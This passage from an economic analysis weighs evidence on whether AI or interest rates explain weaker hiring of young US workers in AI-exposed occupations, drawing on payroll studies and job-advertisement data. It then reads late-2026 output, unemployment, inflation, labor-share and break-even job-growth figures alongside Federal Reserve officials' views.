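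This is evidence against a large effect on graduates as a group. It does not rule out a serious effect on computer science graduates, because most graduates study something else and a survey of this size gives imprecise estimates for a group spanning only a few years. Some graduates may also have taken jobs that don't need a degree, and would not be counted as unemployed.

Hiring of young graduates was also changing long before AI could have affected it. Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says* describes earlier research by Kaymak and Alexander Cline on graduates aged 22 to 27. Before 2000 they left unemployment faster than young people with only a high school education, but that advantage has been shrinking since. A study that compares exposed and less exposed young workers before and after 2022 is partly comparing graduates with non-graduates,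 so a twenty-year trend that simply continued can look like an effect of AI.

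## Separating AI from interest rates and earlier over-hiring

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and young people in AI-exposed occupations began to fall behind at about the same time. But the Fed had started raising interest rates eight months earlier, just after a burst of hiring at software companies, banks and consultancies. Many exposed workers are in those industries. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, calculate that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with fewer than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

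Suppose high interest rates cut employment by 8% in rate-sensitive industries, and AI cuts it by 4% in exposed occupations. If 80% of exposed workers but only 20% of other workers are in rate-sensitive industries, employment falls by 10.4% among exposed workers and by 1.6% among the rest. The gap is 8.8 points, but AI caused only 4 of them. An analyst who knew which industries were rate-sensitive could recover the 4 by comparing exposed and less exposed workers within them. This example applies Abraham and Katz's objection about cyclical sensitivity to occupations.

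### The payroll study

Household surveys include too few young programmers or bookkeepers to track them month by month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They rank occupations by a language-model exposure score, divide them into fifths, and compare each fifth's headcount with its November 2022 level.

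In the August 2026 revision, employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

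The earlier headline figures, 13% and then 16% in the 2025 version, came from a regression that removes changes common to a whole firm. The 19% figure does not include this adjustment, so it is not directly comparable with them. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened over the following year.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, which is consistent with the Fed studies of worker flows.

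### Comparing workers inside the same firm

A bank that needs to save money may stop hiring both analysts and security guards. To keep that kind of decision from looking like an AI effect, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate

log E(*y*) = *α*(firm, exposure group) + *β*(firm, month) + *γ*(exposure group, month),

where *y* is the number of young employees that a firm has in one exposure group in one month. The *α* terms allow each firm its usual mix of staff, and the *β* terms absorb anything that changes all of its groups by the same percentage. If the bank cuts young analysts and guards by 10% each, *β* falls and *γ* does not move. If it cuts analysts by 15% and guards by 10%, *γ* for analysts registers the difference, about −6%.

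The table gives *γ* for ages 22 to 25, relative to the least exposed fifth and converted to percentages. The *p*-value, in parentheses, is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero.

| Version of the data | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025, firms with many young staff | −11.0% (0.02) | −10.0% (0.02) |
| To June 2026, same rules for choosing firms | −5.2% (0.26) | −12.0% (0.02) |
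| To June 2026, looser rules | −6.6% (0.03) | −10.7% (0.003) |

For the most exposed fifth, the estimate has halved since the first version, while the unadjusted gap has grown. The revision extended the data, improved the match between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores, and filled in missing occupation codes, which affected roughly 30% of the sample. An estimate that changes this much when researchers clean the data is weak support for a precise number. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is steadier. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

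The firm adjustment can also remove part of AI's effect. If a company buys an AI system and freezes all hiring until it knows how many people it needs, the regression assigns the freeze to *β*.

### Interest rates, education and the pandemic boom

The researchers also compare whole occupations and control for their other characteristics. The next table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms that ADP has observed since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

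| Control | Difference, points | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates changes almost nothing, but the control may be a poor measure. It uses estimates by Gregor Zens and two co-authors of how each occupation's employment responded to monetary policy before 2020. They found that construction employment was very sensitive and that most AI-exposed work was less so. Iscenko and Curto Millet, however, cite the same paper as evidence that monetary policy disproportionately affects workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Both readings may be right, because the tasks that older machines could automate are not the ones that language models do best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues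 acknowledge that the measure mostly captures effects on goods industries and may miss what the 2022 rate increases did to office work.

Education matters much more, since controlling for it halves the gap. If AI is good at what universities teach, an occupation's share of graduates partly measures AI's effect, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to find. If something else hurt graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of their schooling, the smaller figure is better. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, so a forecaster should use the full range from 9 to 18 points.

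The researchers test the over-hiring explanation by looking at employment before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It had lost all of that by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points further, whereas a correction of the pandemic boom should have stopped at the old level. This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because exposed workers were ahead in mid-2020 partly because waiters and shop assistants had lost their jobs in the pandemic. Their lead closed when restaurants rehired, which doesn't show that software firms had corrected their own over-hiring from 2021. A more direct test is to drop the technology sector. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, the gap is 19 points overall, 19 without computer occupations and 17 without technology firms. Over-hiring by technology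 companies therefore cannot be the main explanation, though other employers may have over-hired too.

ADP's clients also may not be representative of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing by about 13% in the most exposed jobs and shrinking by about 12% in the least exposed. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. The rest could be reallocation, if graduates who were no longer being hired by private companies found office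 jobs at hospitals and public agencies outside the ADP sample.

### A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group first

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, think rising interest rates explain most of the decline. They counted 238 million online job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and dropped sharply for the rest of the year. They also doubt that companies could have reorganized around AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

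They then explain why the young would suffer most from any slowdown in hiring. Take an occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and suppose it hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22-to-25 group, and no new 22-year-olds join it, so the group shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300. The next group up also loses its oldest members, but last year's 25-year-olds replace them, so its size does not change.

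A much milder slowdown is enough to match the payroll data. If firms permanently hire 12% fewer 22-year-olds, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 is 3% lower after one year, 6% after two and 9% after three. After 43 months, the time from November 2022 to June 2026, it is 11% lower, which is the actual decline in the two most exposed fifths. Workers aged 26 to 30 would not be affected until the fifth year.

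This somewhat weakens two of the payroll study's arguments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use experienced workers as a comparison because a shock to the whole industry should have hurt them too. In the example, such a shock does not hurt them for at least several years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also stress that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But a single lasting drop in hiring would widen the gap for four years without any new cause, and rates in 2026 were still far above the near-zero level of early 2022. The rate at which exposed occupations hire young people is therefore a better indicator than the number they employ. Ahn and Carollo's finding that exposed workers' job prospects improved in early 2026 is compatible with a payroll gap that was still growing.

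The aging arithmetic cannot explain why hiring weakened in exposed occupations while young people's employment grew by 10% elsewhere. Interest rates or AI might be the reason, and either would produce the same age pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also reply that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations by more than the number needed to replace those who age out. They find a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, where people start at various ages.

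Iscenko and Curto Millet offer one piece of evidence about the cause. In the most exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen more. But in payroll records, the junior share of new hires fell between 2019 and 2025 by about 1 percentage point more for each standard deviation of AI exposure. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles, found that most of this relationship disappears after allowing for remote work. The result seems to depend on the data used.

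The two sides are closer on timing. In their February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 with the firm adjustment. They conceded that other factors caused at least part of the earlier decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation therefore works well for 2022 and 2023 but is less convincing for later years. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young exposed workers in the US and the UK, but they also date its start to 2022.

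### Unemployment claims and graduates before ChatGPT

Unemployment insurance records show the same early start. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) approximate a worker's risk of claiming benefits by dividing the number of claimants by employment for 22 broad occupation groups in each state. That risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising faster.

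They then tested whether interest rates could explain this. In a model without interest rates, exposure has a large and highly significant effect after November 2022. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Fed's rate, the post-ChatGPT terms become insignificant and add almost nothing to the model's fit. The rate alone predicts most of the narrowing.

This is a serious problem for any study that treats November 2022 as the starting date and ignores monetary policy, but it is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. The 22 groups are coarse, and one that combines secretaries with customer service agents can hide a drop in either. Unemployment risk was also unusually low in early 2022, so part of the increase is a return to normal. Most important, many graduates looking for a first job cannot claim benefits, so the records omit many of the people who appear most affected.

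Using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, Frank and colleagues found that people who graduated from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and that this difference began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also scored university courses by how much of the content language models could handle. After the release, graduates who had taken more high-scoring courses found work sooner, and they earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. This is some evidence against the idea that AI has devalued such skills. However, the analysis excludes anyone who found no job within three years, and a shrinking occupation may be hiring only its strongest applicants.

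### Studies of people who actually use AI

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, but they found signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. Their findings are close to the Fed economists', though with somewhat less unemployment.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to government records of pay, hours and employment. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, with little uncertainty, and that workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor destroyed more jobs than others. Early-career employment also fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard's comparisons indicated that AI was not the cause. According to Frank and colleagues, chatbot use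 was nearly universal in supportive workplaces by the second round of the study, but still had no measurable effect on earnings. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had done so before ChatGPT existed.

This design has the advantage of measuring AI use instead of inferring it from job descriptions. A precise estimate of zero is also more informative than an imprecise estimate that is statistically insignificant. The results may not transfer to American firms, which can hire and fire more freely. They also apply more to chatbots that assist employees than to systems that do a whole task, which companies began to deploy later.

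### How much the exposure measure matters

Researchers can score a job's exposure to AI by asking people or language models which tasks AI could do, by matching job descriptions to patents, or by counting what people use AI for. In a 2026 review of the research, Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. If a study of potential exposure finds that the number of secretaries fell, AI may have contributed little to the decline.

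The main results hold under most measures of exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, and young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% on all of them. Frank and colleagues found similar timing with other scores, including one based on use of Anthropic's Claude. The Brookings review cites Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found in the household survey that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations, with only small differences between measures. Ahn and Carollo, using the same survey, found the largest rise among the most exposed 4% of workers. These findings probably differ more because of how the researchers grouped workers and which years they covered than because of the scores.

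The kind of use makes a bigger difference. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use and overall use in one regression. For each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 10%, an effect that shrank steadily with age. Collaborative use had no significant effect on young workers' employment and went with slightly higher employment among people over 40. Newer usage data gave nearly the same results. This is the study's best evidence for an AI effect, since there is no obvious reason interest rates would affect occupations differently depending on how people use AI. It is still a correlation across occupations, and people may hand over tasks mostly in routine jobs that were already in decline.

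### When employers blame AI

Employers know why they cut jobs, but the reasons they give may not avoid these difficulties. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons companies give for them. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October. The total for the first eleven months was 692,510, 41% less than a year earlier.

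According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, companies attributed 28% of November's job cuts (20,992) to AI and 33% to market and economic conditions. In the year to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total. That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025, when the implied count was about 55,000, less than 5% of the total. AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. Government cuts, which were exceptionally high in 2025, account for more than half of the decline in total cuts.

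Even at face value, the AI count is small. It averages about 13,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month. It is also erratic. November's figure was more than sixteen times October's, so a few large companies can move it. The count covers planned cuts, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive of the firm, says that the companies citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer products. This spread across industries is probably more informative than the monthly total.

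Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors reward firms that seem to be using AI well, and Brookings observes that blaming AI is more flattering to a chief executive than admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic. Journalists call this "AI washing". As voters turn against AI, companies may also have a growing incentive to hide its role, because one that expects protests has reason to call the same cuts "restructuring". The size of either bias is unknown, so the trend in the count could reflect a change in what companies are willing to say.

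The count would understate AI's effect even if every company were candid, because most of the evidence concerns hiring, and companies don't announce the positions they leave unfilled. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists saw no AI-driven wave of layoffs in November 2026 but expected larger displacement after 2027.

Employers' statements about the future are more encouraging, but no more reliable. Frank and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles that complement AI, and more spending on training. These answers need checking against payrolls, because an employer may sincerely plan to retrain people and then find that hiring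 fewer is cheaper.

### Designs that could isolate AI

The cleanest test would be to give some employers AI for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans. A vendor with a waiting list could supply its customer service system to a randomly chosen half of the waiting firms first, and researchers could compare hiring in the two groups. Interest rates would affect both groups equally.

Without an experiment, a researcher can compare exposed and other jobs at firms that adopted AI, then do the same at firms that did not:

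| Change in employment | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that adopted AI | −8% | −3% | −5 points |
| Firms that did not | −5% | −2% | −3 points |

In this invented case, 3 of the 5 points also occur where there is no AI, so only 2 might be due to AI. The calculation removes any shock that hits exposed jobs equally at both kinds of firm. It exaggerates the effect if firms under pressure to cut office staff are also quicker to buy AI. It also goes wrong if adopters take customers from their rivals, because AI would then be reducing employment at the comparison firms too.

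Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment declined sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). This conflicts with the Danish result, which may be because the studies define adopters differently as well as covering different countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot compare adopters with other firms because ADP removes firms' names. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, but those states probably also have more technology companies.

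Timing could help separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates if researchers use more than one date. Interest rates change for everyone at once, while AI became useful for writing code, answering customers and preparing accounts at different times. If hiring weakened in each occupation soon after AI could do its main tasks, a shock common to all occupations would be an unlikely explanation. The pattern would be less clear if employers changed their hiring in anticipation of AI, as Frank and colleagues warn.

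### A gap between groups is not a loss of jobs

Even a perfectly identified gap would leave the question of total employment open. In each of these three economies, exposed and less exposed occupations start with 100 workers each, and the exposed group ends up 20% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

| | Exposed | Less exposed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs disappear | 80 | 100 | 180 |
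| Workers move | 89 | 111 | 200 |
| Everything grows | 100 | 125 | 225 |

Unemployment could be severe in the first economy and normal in the other two, yet a study of the gap would give the same result for all three. In the second, every worker who moves counts twice, as a loss to the exposed group and as a gain to the comparison group. If there would have been 100 programmers and 100 nurses, but 10 of the would-be programmers became nurses instead, there would be 18% fewer programmers than nurses. That is almost the figure in the payroll study, but total employment would be unchanged.

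The payroll data do include totals for young people. The two most exposed fifths had 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, so their 11% decline cut the group's employment by about 6 points. Growth elsewhere added back about 4, leaving the group's employment 1.9% lower. That is closer to the second economy than to the first, although the data cannot show whether the people missing from exposed jobs took the jobs added elsewhere. The data also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a general weakness in spending. A demand shortfall that cut employment by the same percentage in every occupation would leave the gap at 19%, however many people it put out of work.

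## Output, prices, wages and labor supply

Total output and prices should still show a demand shortfall that a comparison of occupations would miss. When customers cut back, firms sell less and have a harder time raising prices, so output growth and inflation fall together. If firms have plenty of customers but can't find the workers they need, output stays strong and inflation stays firm, even while unemployment rises.

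### The price-and-quantity test

| | Inflation falling | Inflation firm or rising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Output weak** | Demand shortfall | Supply shock, such as dearer oil, or a shrinking workforce |
| **Output strong** | Productivity growing faster than spending | Spending boom; if unemployment is also rising, costly reallocation |

In the bottom-left cell, output grows but output per hour grows faster, which is the case that weakened Cook's argument. Falling inflation would reveal this case, because costs would fall and firms with spare capacity would compete on price.

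The test fails when something else is moving prices. Tariffs, for example, can hold inflation up during a demand shortfall and make it look like a boom. A partial remedy is to add output growth and inflation, which gives the growth of total spending in dollars. Suppose spending grows by 5% a year, with output up 3% and prices up 2%. If tariffs then add 2 points to inflation and spending growth stays at 5%, output grows by only 1%. In a demand shortfall, spending growth would fall.

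### Okun's law and faster productivity

In 1962 the economist Arthur Okun described a regular link between output and unemployment in the United States. In the version economists now commonly use, unemployment falls by about half a point for each point that output growth exceeds a threshold:

change in *u* = −0.5 × (*g* − *g*\*)

Here *g* is output growth and *g*\* is the growth rate that keeps unemployment steady. *g*\* roughly equals productivity growth plus labor force growth, because output grows at about that rate when the share of the labor force with jobs stays the same.

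If AI raises productivity growth, output must grow faster to keep unemployment from rising, and a forecaster who keeps using the old threshold can get the direction of unemployment wrong. In the table, the labor force grows by 0.5% a year and output by 3%.

| Productivity growth | Threshold *g*\* | Change in unemployment over the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 points |
| 2.5% | 3.0% | 0 |
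| 3.5% | 4.0% | +0.5 points |

The rise in the last row may be an underestimate. The usual ratio is about one half because firms in an ordinary slump keep some idle staff and shorten hours, and some people who lose their jobs stop looking. A firm whose software has taken over a task has less reason to keep idle staff.

A shrinking labor force lowers the threshold. If productivity growth rises by a point while labor force growth falls by a point, *g*\* doesn't change, but all of the growth now comes from productivity and the economy adds no jobs.

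### Guessing the natural rate while it moves

Economists usually infer the natural rate of unemployment from inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected and no special factor explains it, unemployment is probably below the natural rate. As a formula, the natural rate is

*u*\* = *u* + (*π* − *π*ᵉ − *z*)/*κ*,

where *π* is inflation, *π*ᵉ is expected inflation, *z* is the contribution of special factors such as oil, and *κ* measures how much inflation rises when unemployment falls by a point.

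Most of the figures here come from the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September. Unemployment was 4.1% in August, and longer-term inflation expectations were consistent with the Fed's 2% target. Core inflation, which leaves out energy and many foods, was 3.2% under a method that the statistical agency was about to adopt. Fed staff attributed most of the past year's rise in inflation to tariffs, energy and input costs, and the AI buildout's effect on the prices of technology goods. With *κ* at an illustrative 0.3, the natural rate of unemployment is 4.1% if those factors added 1.2 points to inflation, 4.8% if they added 1.0, and 3.4% if they added 1.4.

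Nobody can measure the special factors to within 0.2 percentage points. The new method alone lowered measured core inflation by that much, from 3.4% to 3.2%. Ahn and Carollo's estimate of AI's effect on the natural rate is far too small for this method to detect.

Williams (2026), the president of the New York Fed, mainly discussed productivity in *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, but also listed the natural rate among the things that central banks struggle to see changing. He said that "real-time identification of structural change is extraordinarily difficult" (Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026)). Expectations adjust slowly, so a permanent rise in productivity growth at first looks much like a temporary one.

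Officials still have to use some estimate of the natural rate. In a May speech on the Bank for International Settlements website, Cook judged that April's unemployment rate of 4.3% was in line with such estimates and that labor supply and demand were roughly balanced. By November the unemployment rate had fallen to 4.0%. Whether that meant an overheated labor market depends on whether the natural rate had also fallen.

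### The labor share

The labor share equals hourly pay, including benefits, divided by the value of an hour's output, so its growth rate is approximately

pay growth − growth in output prices − productivity growth.

If pay and prices both rise by 3% and productivity by 2.1%, the labor share falls by 2.1%, from 50% of income to about 49%.

Workers' share of gross domestic income was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

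Displacement lowers labor's share of income in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. But the share can also fall after a slump without any change in technology, because workers who can't find other jobs accept smaller raises. A lower share can itself weaken demand, as in Chen's model. The short-run pattern is a little more informative, since in many past recessions profits fell faster than pay and the share rose at first. A fall during strong growth is therefore somewhat better evidence of displacement than of a new demand shortfall.

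Some of the decline in the labor share may have nothing to do with either. Gross domestic income includes tariff revenue, so if firms pass a tariff on to customers, total income rises and the workers' share of it falls. If workers receive 50.2 of every 100 dollars and tariffs add another dollar, their share drops to 49.7% although nobody's pay has changed. Total income also includes depreciation, which is high for AI chips because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years. A forecaster could subtract tariffs and depreciation from total income, then check whether the labor share has fallen most in the industries that use AI most.

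### How few new jobs are enough

Weak job growth may also mean that few additional people want jobs. The *break-even rate* of job growth is the number of jobs that employers must add each month to keep unemployment steady. Chicago Fed economists calculate it as the monthly change in trend employment:

trend employment = population × trend participation rate × (1 − natural rate) × survey adjustment

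The participation rate is the share of people who are working or looking for work. The survey adjustment converts the household survey's count of people with jobs into a count of jobs on payrolls.

Small changes in participation can greatly change how many new jobs the economy needs to keep unemployment steady. If a population of 275 million grows by 100,000 a month, with 62% participating, a natural unemployment rate of 4.2% and no survey adjustment, the economy needs about 59,000 new jobs a month. If trend participation also falls by 0.02 percentage points a month because more people are reaching retirement age, it needs only about 7,000.

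The Dallas Fed estimated that the break-even rate peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in mid-2023 and then fell to about 30,000, half because of slower population growth and half because of changes in labor force participation. The Dallas Fed's *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue* (Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou) revised this estimate using better data on unauthorized immigration. Fortune's *The labor market could become so backward* (2026) reports that the revised rate was slightly negative in the summer and fall of 2025, and that the consultancy Oxford Economics put the rate at about 50,000 in mid-2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) gives a range, mainly because immigration is so uncertain. Researchers at the Fed's Board of Governors found a rate near zero, according to the Washington Examiner's *Friday's jobs report is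 better than it looks*.

| Period | Break-even jobs per month | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | about 250,000 | Dallas Fed |
| April 2025 | 153,000 | St. Louis Fed |
| August 2025 | 32,000 to 82,000 | St. Louis Fed |
| Summer and fall 2025 | slightly below zero | Dallas Fed, revised |
| 2026 | 15,000 to 87,000 | St. Louis Fed |
| 2026 | under 10,000 | Fed Board |
| July 2026 | about 50,000 | Oxford Economics |

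The surge in job seekers may also explain part of the rise in unemployment after 2022. In late 2023 and early 2024, job growth often fell short of the very high break-even rate, and unemployment drifted up. Unemployment stabilized later, when both job growth and the break-even rate were lower. Analysts looking for AI's effect on national unemployment over those years should allow for the surge.

The measure's weakness is that two of its inputs, the natural rate and trend participation, are themselves in dispute. If AI made jobs so hard to find that many graduates and older office workers gave up looking, participation would fall. An economist who treated that fall as part of the trend would lower the break-even rate, and the missing jobs would look harmless.

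The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 is one check, since few of them are students or retired. Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey* (2026) reports a rate of 80.7% in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average. This is good evidence that aging and lower immigration explain most of the slowdown in job growth, but the rate leaves out people in their early twenties, for whom the evidence of an AI effect is strongest.

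### The US figures for late 2026

| Figure | Diagnosis it favors | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output growth, third quarter: 4.3% annual rate | Against a demand shortfall | One quarter, with heavy AI investment |
| Output per hour: up 2.1% on the year | None | At the low end of its two-year range |
| Payrolls, November: −6,000 | Demand shortfall or weak labor supply | Sampling error is larger than the change |
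| Unemployment, November: 4.0% | Against a demand shortfall | The labor force shrank |
| Hourly pay: up 3.0% on the year | Demand shortfall | Few workers are changing jobs |
| Inflation: near 4% | Against a demand shortfall | Tariffs and energy |
| Labor share: 49.6% | Displacement, weakly | Also fits a past shortfall |

The output figure is the government's second estimate, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The productivity figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release, and the November labor market figures come from Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026).

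There was no general demand shortfall in the third quarter. If output prices rose at an annual rate of even 3%, total spending on American output grew at more than 7%. In the first half of the year, household spending and private investment together had been growing faster than GDP, according to the Federal Reserve minutes.

Okun's law held up reasonably well too. Output grew at an annual rate of 2.4% in the first half (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*), so growth averaged about 3% over three quarters. With a growth threshold of 2%, unemployment should have fallen about 0.4 points from December's 4.4%. By August it had fallen 0.3 points. A threshold of 1.5% predicts a fall of 0.6 points and a threshold of 2.5% a fall of 0.2, so the data don't settle which threshold is right. But they show no sign of Barr's jobless boom.

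Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took 78,000 off the September and October figures (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). With a break-even rate near zero, though, a loss of 6,000 is close to the change that would keep unemployment steady. The Fed Board's researchers had warned that payrolls could fall by as much as 100,000 in some months of 2026 even if the economy was doing well. The output figure covers July to September, so spending could have weakened since, and another month of job losses would be better evidence of that.

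Pay growth is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. Average hourly earnings grew at the slowest pace since May 2021, about a percentage point less than prices. If employers were short of workers, as both weak labor supply and costly reallocation imply, they should have been bidding up pay. With output per hour up 2.1%, labor cost per unit of output rose only about 1%, so wages were not pushing inflation toward 4%.

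The supply of workers and employers' demand for them had most likely slowed together. If only supply had slowed, pay growth should have picked up, and if only demand had slowed, unemployment should have risen. A slowdown in both would produce few new jobs, steady unemployment and modest raises. Low quitting would hold pay down further, because employers often give raises to match outside offers. These figures can't show why demand for workers had slowed while spending was growing so fast. Possible causes include AI, over-hiring in 2022 and employers' caution after the latest rise in interest rates.

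Industry figures are weak evidence on that question. Health care added 17,000 jobs in November, compared with a monthly average of 30,000 over the previous year. Finance lost 5,000 jobs, and insurance employment fell for the thirteenth month in a row. Insurers employ many people in AI-exposed jobs, but a decline that long could have several causes.

Forecasts for 2027 show how much the break-even rate matters. Professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed expect 62,800 new jobs a month and an average unemployment rate of 4.3%. The Congressional Budget Office expects 31,000 and 4.5%. If the break-even rate were 10,000, adding 62,800 jobs a month would cut unemployment by almost 0.4 points over a year, so the professional forecasters must be assuming a much higher rate. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank expects unemployment to fall below 4% if job growth stays on trend.

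### AI spending now, productivity later

Spending on AI raises demand well before it raises productivity. A data center might cost $100 million, including $70 million of imported servers. The $30 million of construction and other domestic work would add to US output this year and employ electricians. The servers would count as investment, but statisticians would also subtract them as imports, so they would add nothing to GDP when they arrive. An insurer might only later use the servers to settle claims with fewer hours of work.

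By late 2026 the demand effect was easy to see. The Federal Reserve minutes describe robust business investment, strong imports of high-tech equipment and heavy borrowing by cloud companies, which some market commentators linked to higher interest rates on government debt. Rugaber reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that people whose shares have risen spend more, but that lower housing investment was, for now, offsetting data centers' upward pressure on interest rates. That offset is a kind of reallocation. A builder may move from houses to data centers because credit is expensive, whether or not the AI there does useful work.

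The productivity effect is much less clear. The Minneapolis article calls lower inflation from AI possible but "not yet evident". Output per hour in the third quarter was growing no faster than it had over the previous two years. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, used ten-year averages of productivity growth to compare AI with electrification and the internet, and said AI did not yet look as large as its enthusiasts had promised (Daly (2026), in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*). Because a ten-year average would be slow to show a recent change, her comparison counts against only the more extravagant predictions.

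Strong output growth in 2026 is weak evidence that AI was replacing workers, since much of the growth could come from building the machines that run AI. Falling labor costs per unit of output in industries that use AI, measured separately from those that supply it, would be better evidence.

### How Fed officials read the data

In September the Fed voted unanimously to raise rates for the first time since July 2023 (Rogers (2026), in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). In October it voted 10 to 2 to hold the rate at 3.75% to 4%. Its October statement said that job gains had kept pace with the workforce, which is the break-even argument (Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026)). Warsh called employment conditions "quite positive" and said inflation was too high. In public, officials disagreed much more about AI and inflation than about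 jobs.

Irwin reports that Cook thought AI was adding to inflation in the short term and would lower it modestly within a few years, too late to offset the pressure in 2026. She distinguished price rises for chips, computers and software, which should ease as supply catches up, from rising costs of construction, labor and energy, which affect everyone. She argued that using interest rates to fight the price rises in chips, computers and software could be a mistake because "our tools are too blunt to target narrow sectors."

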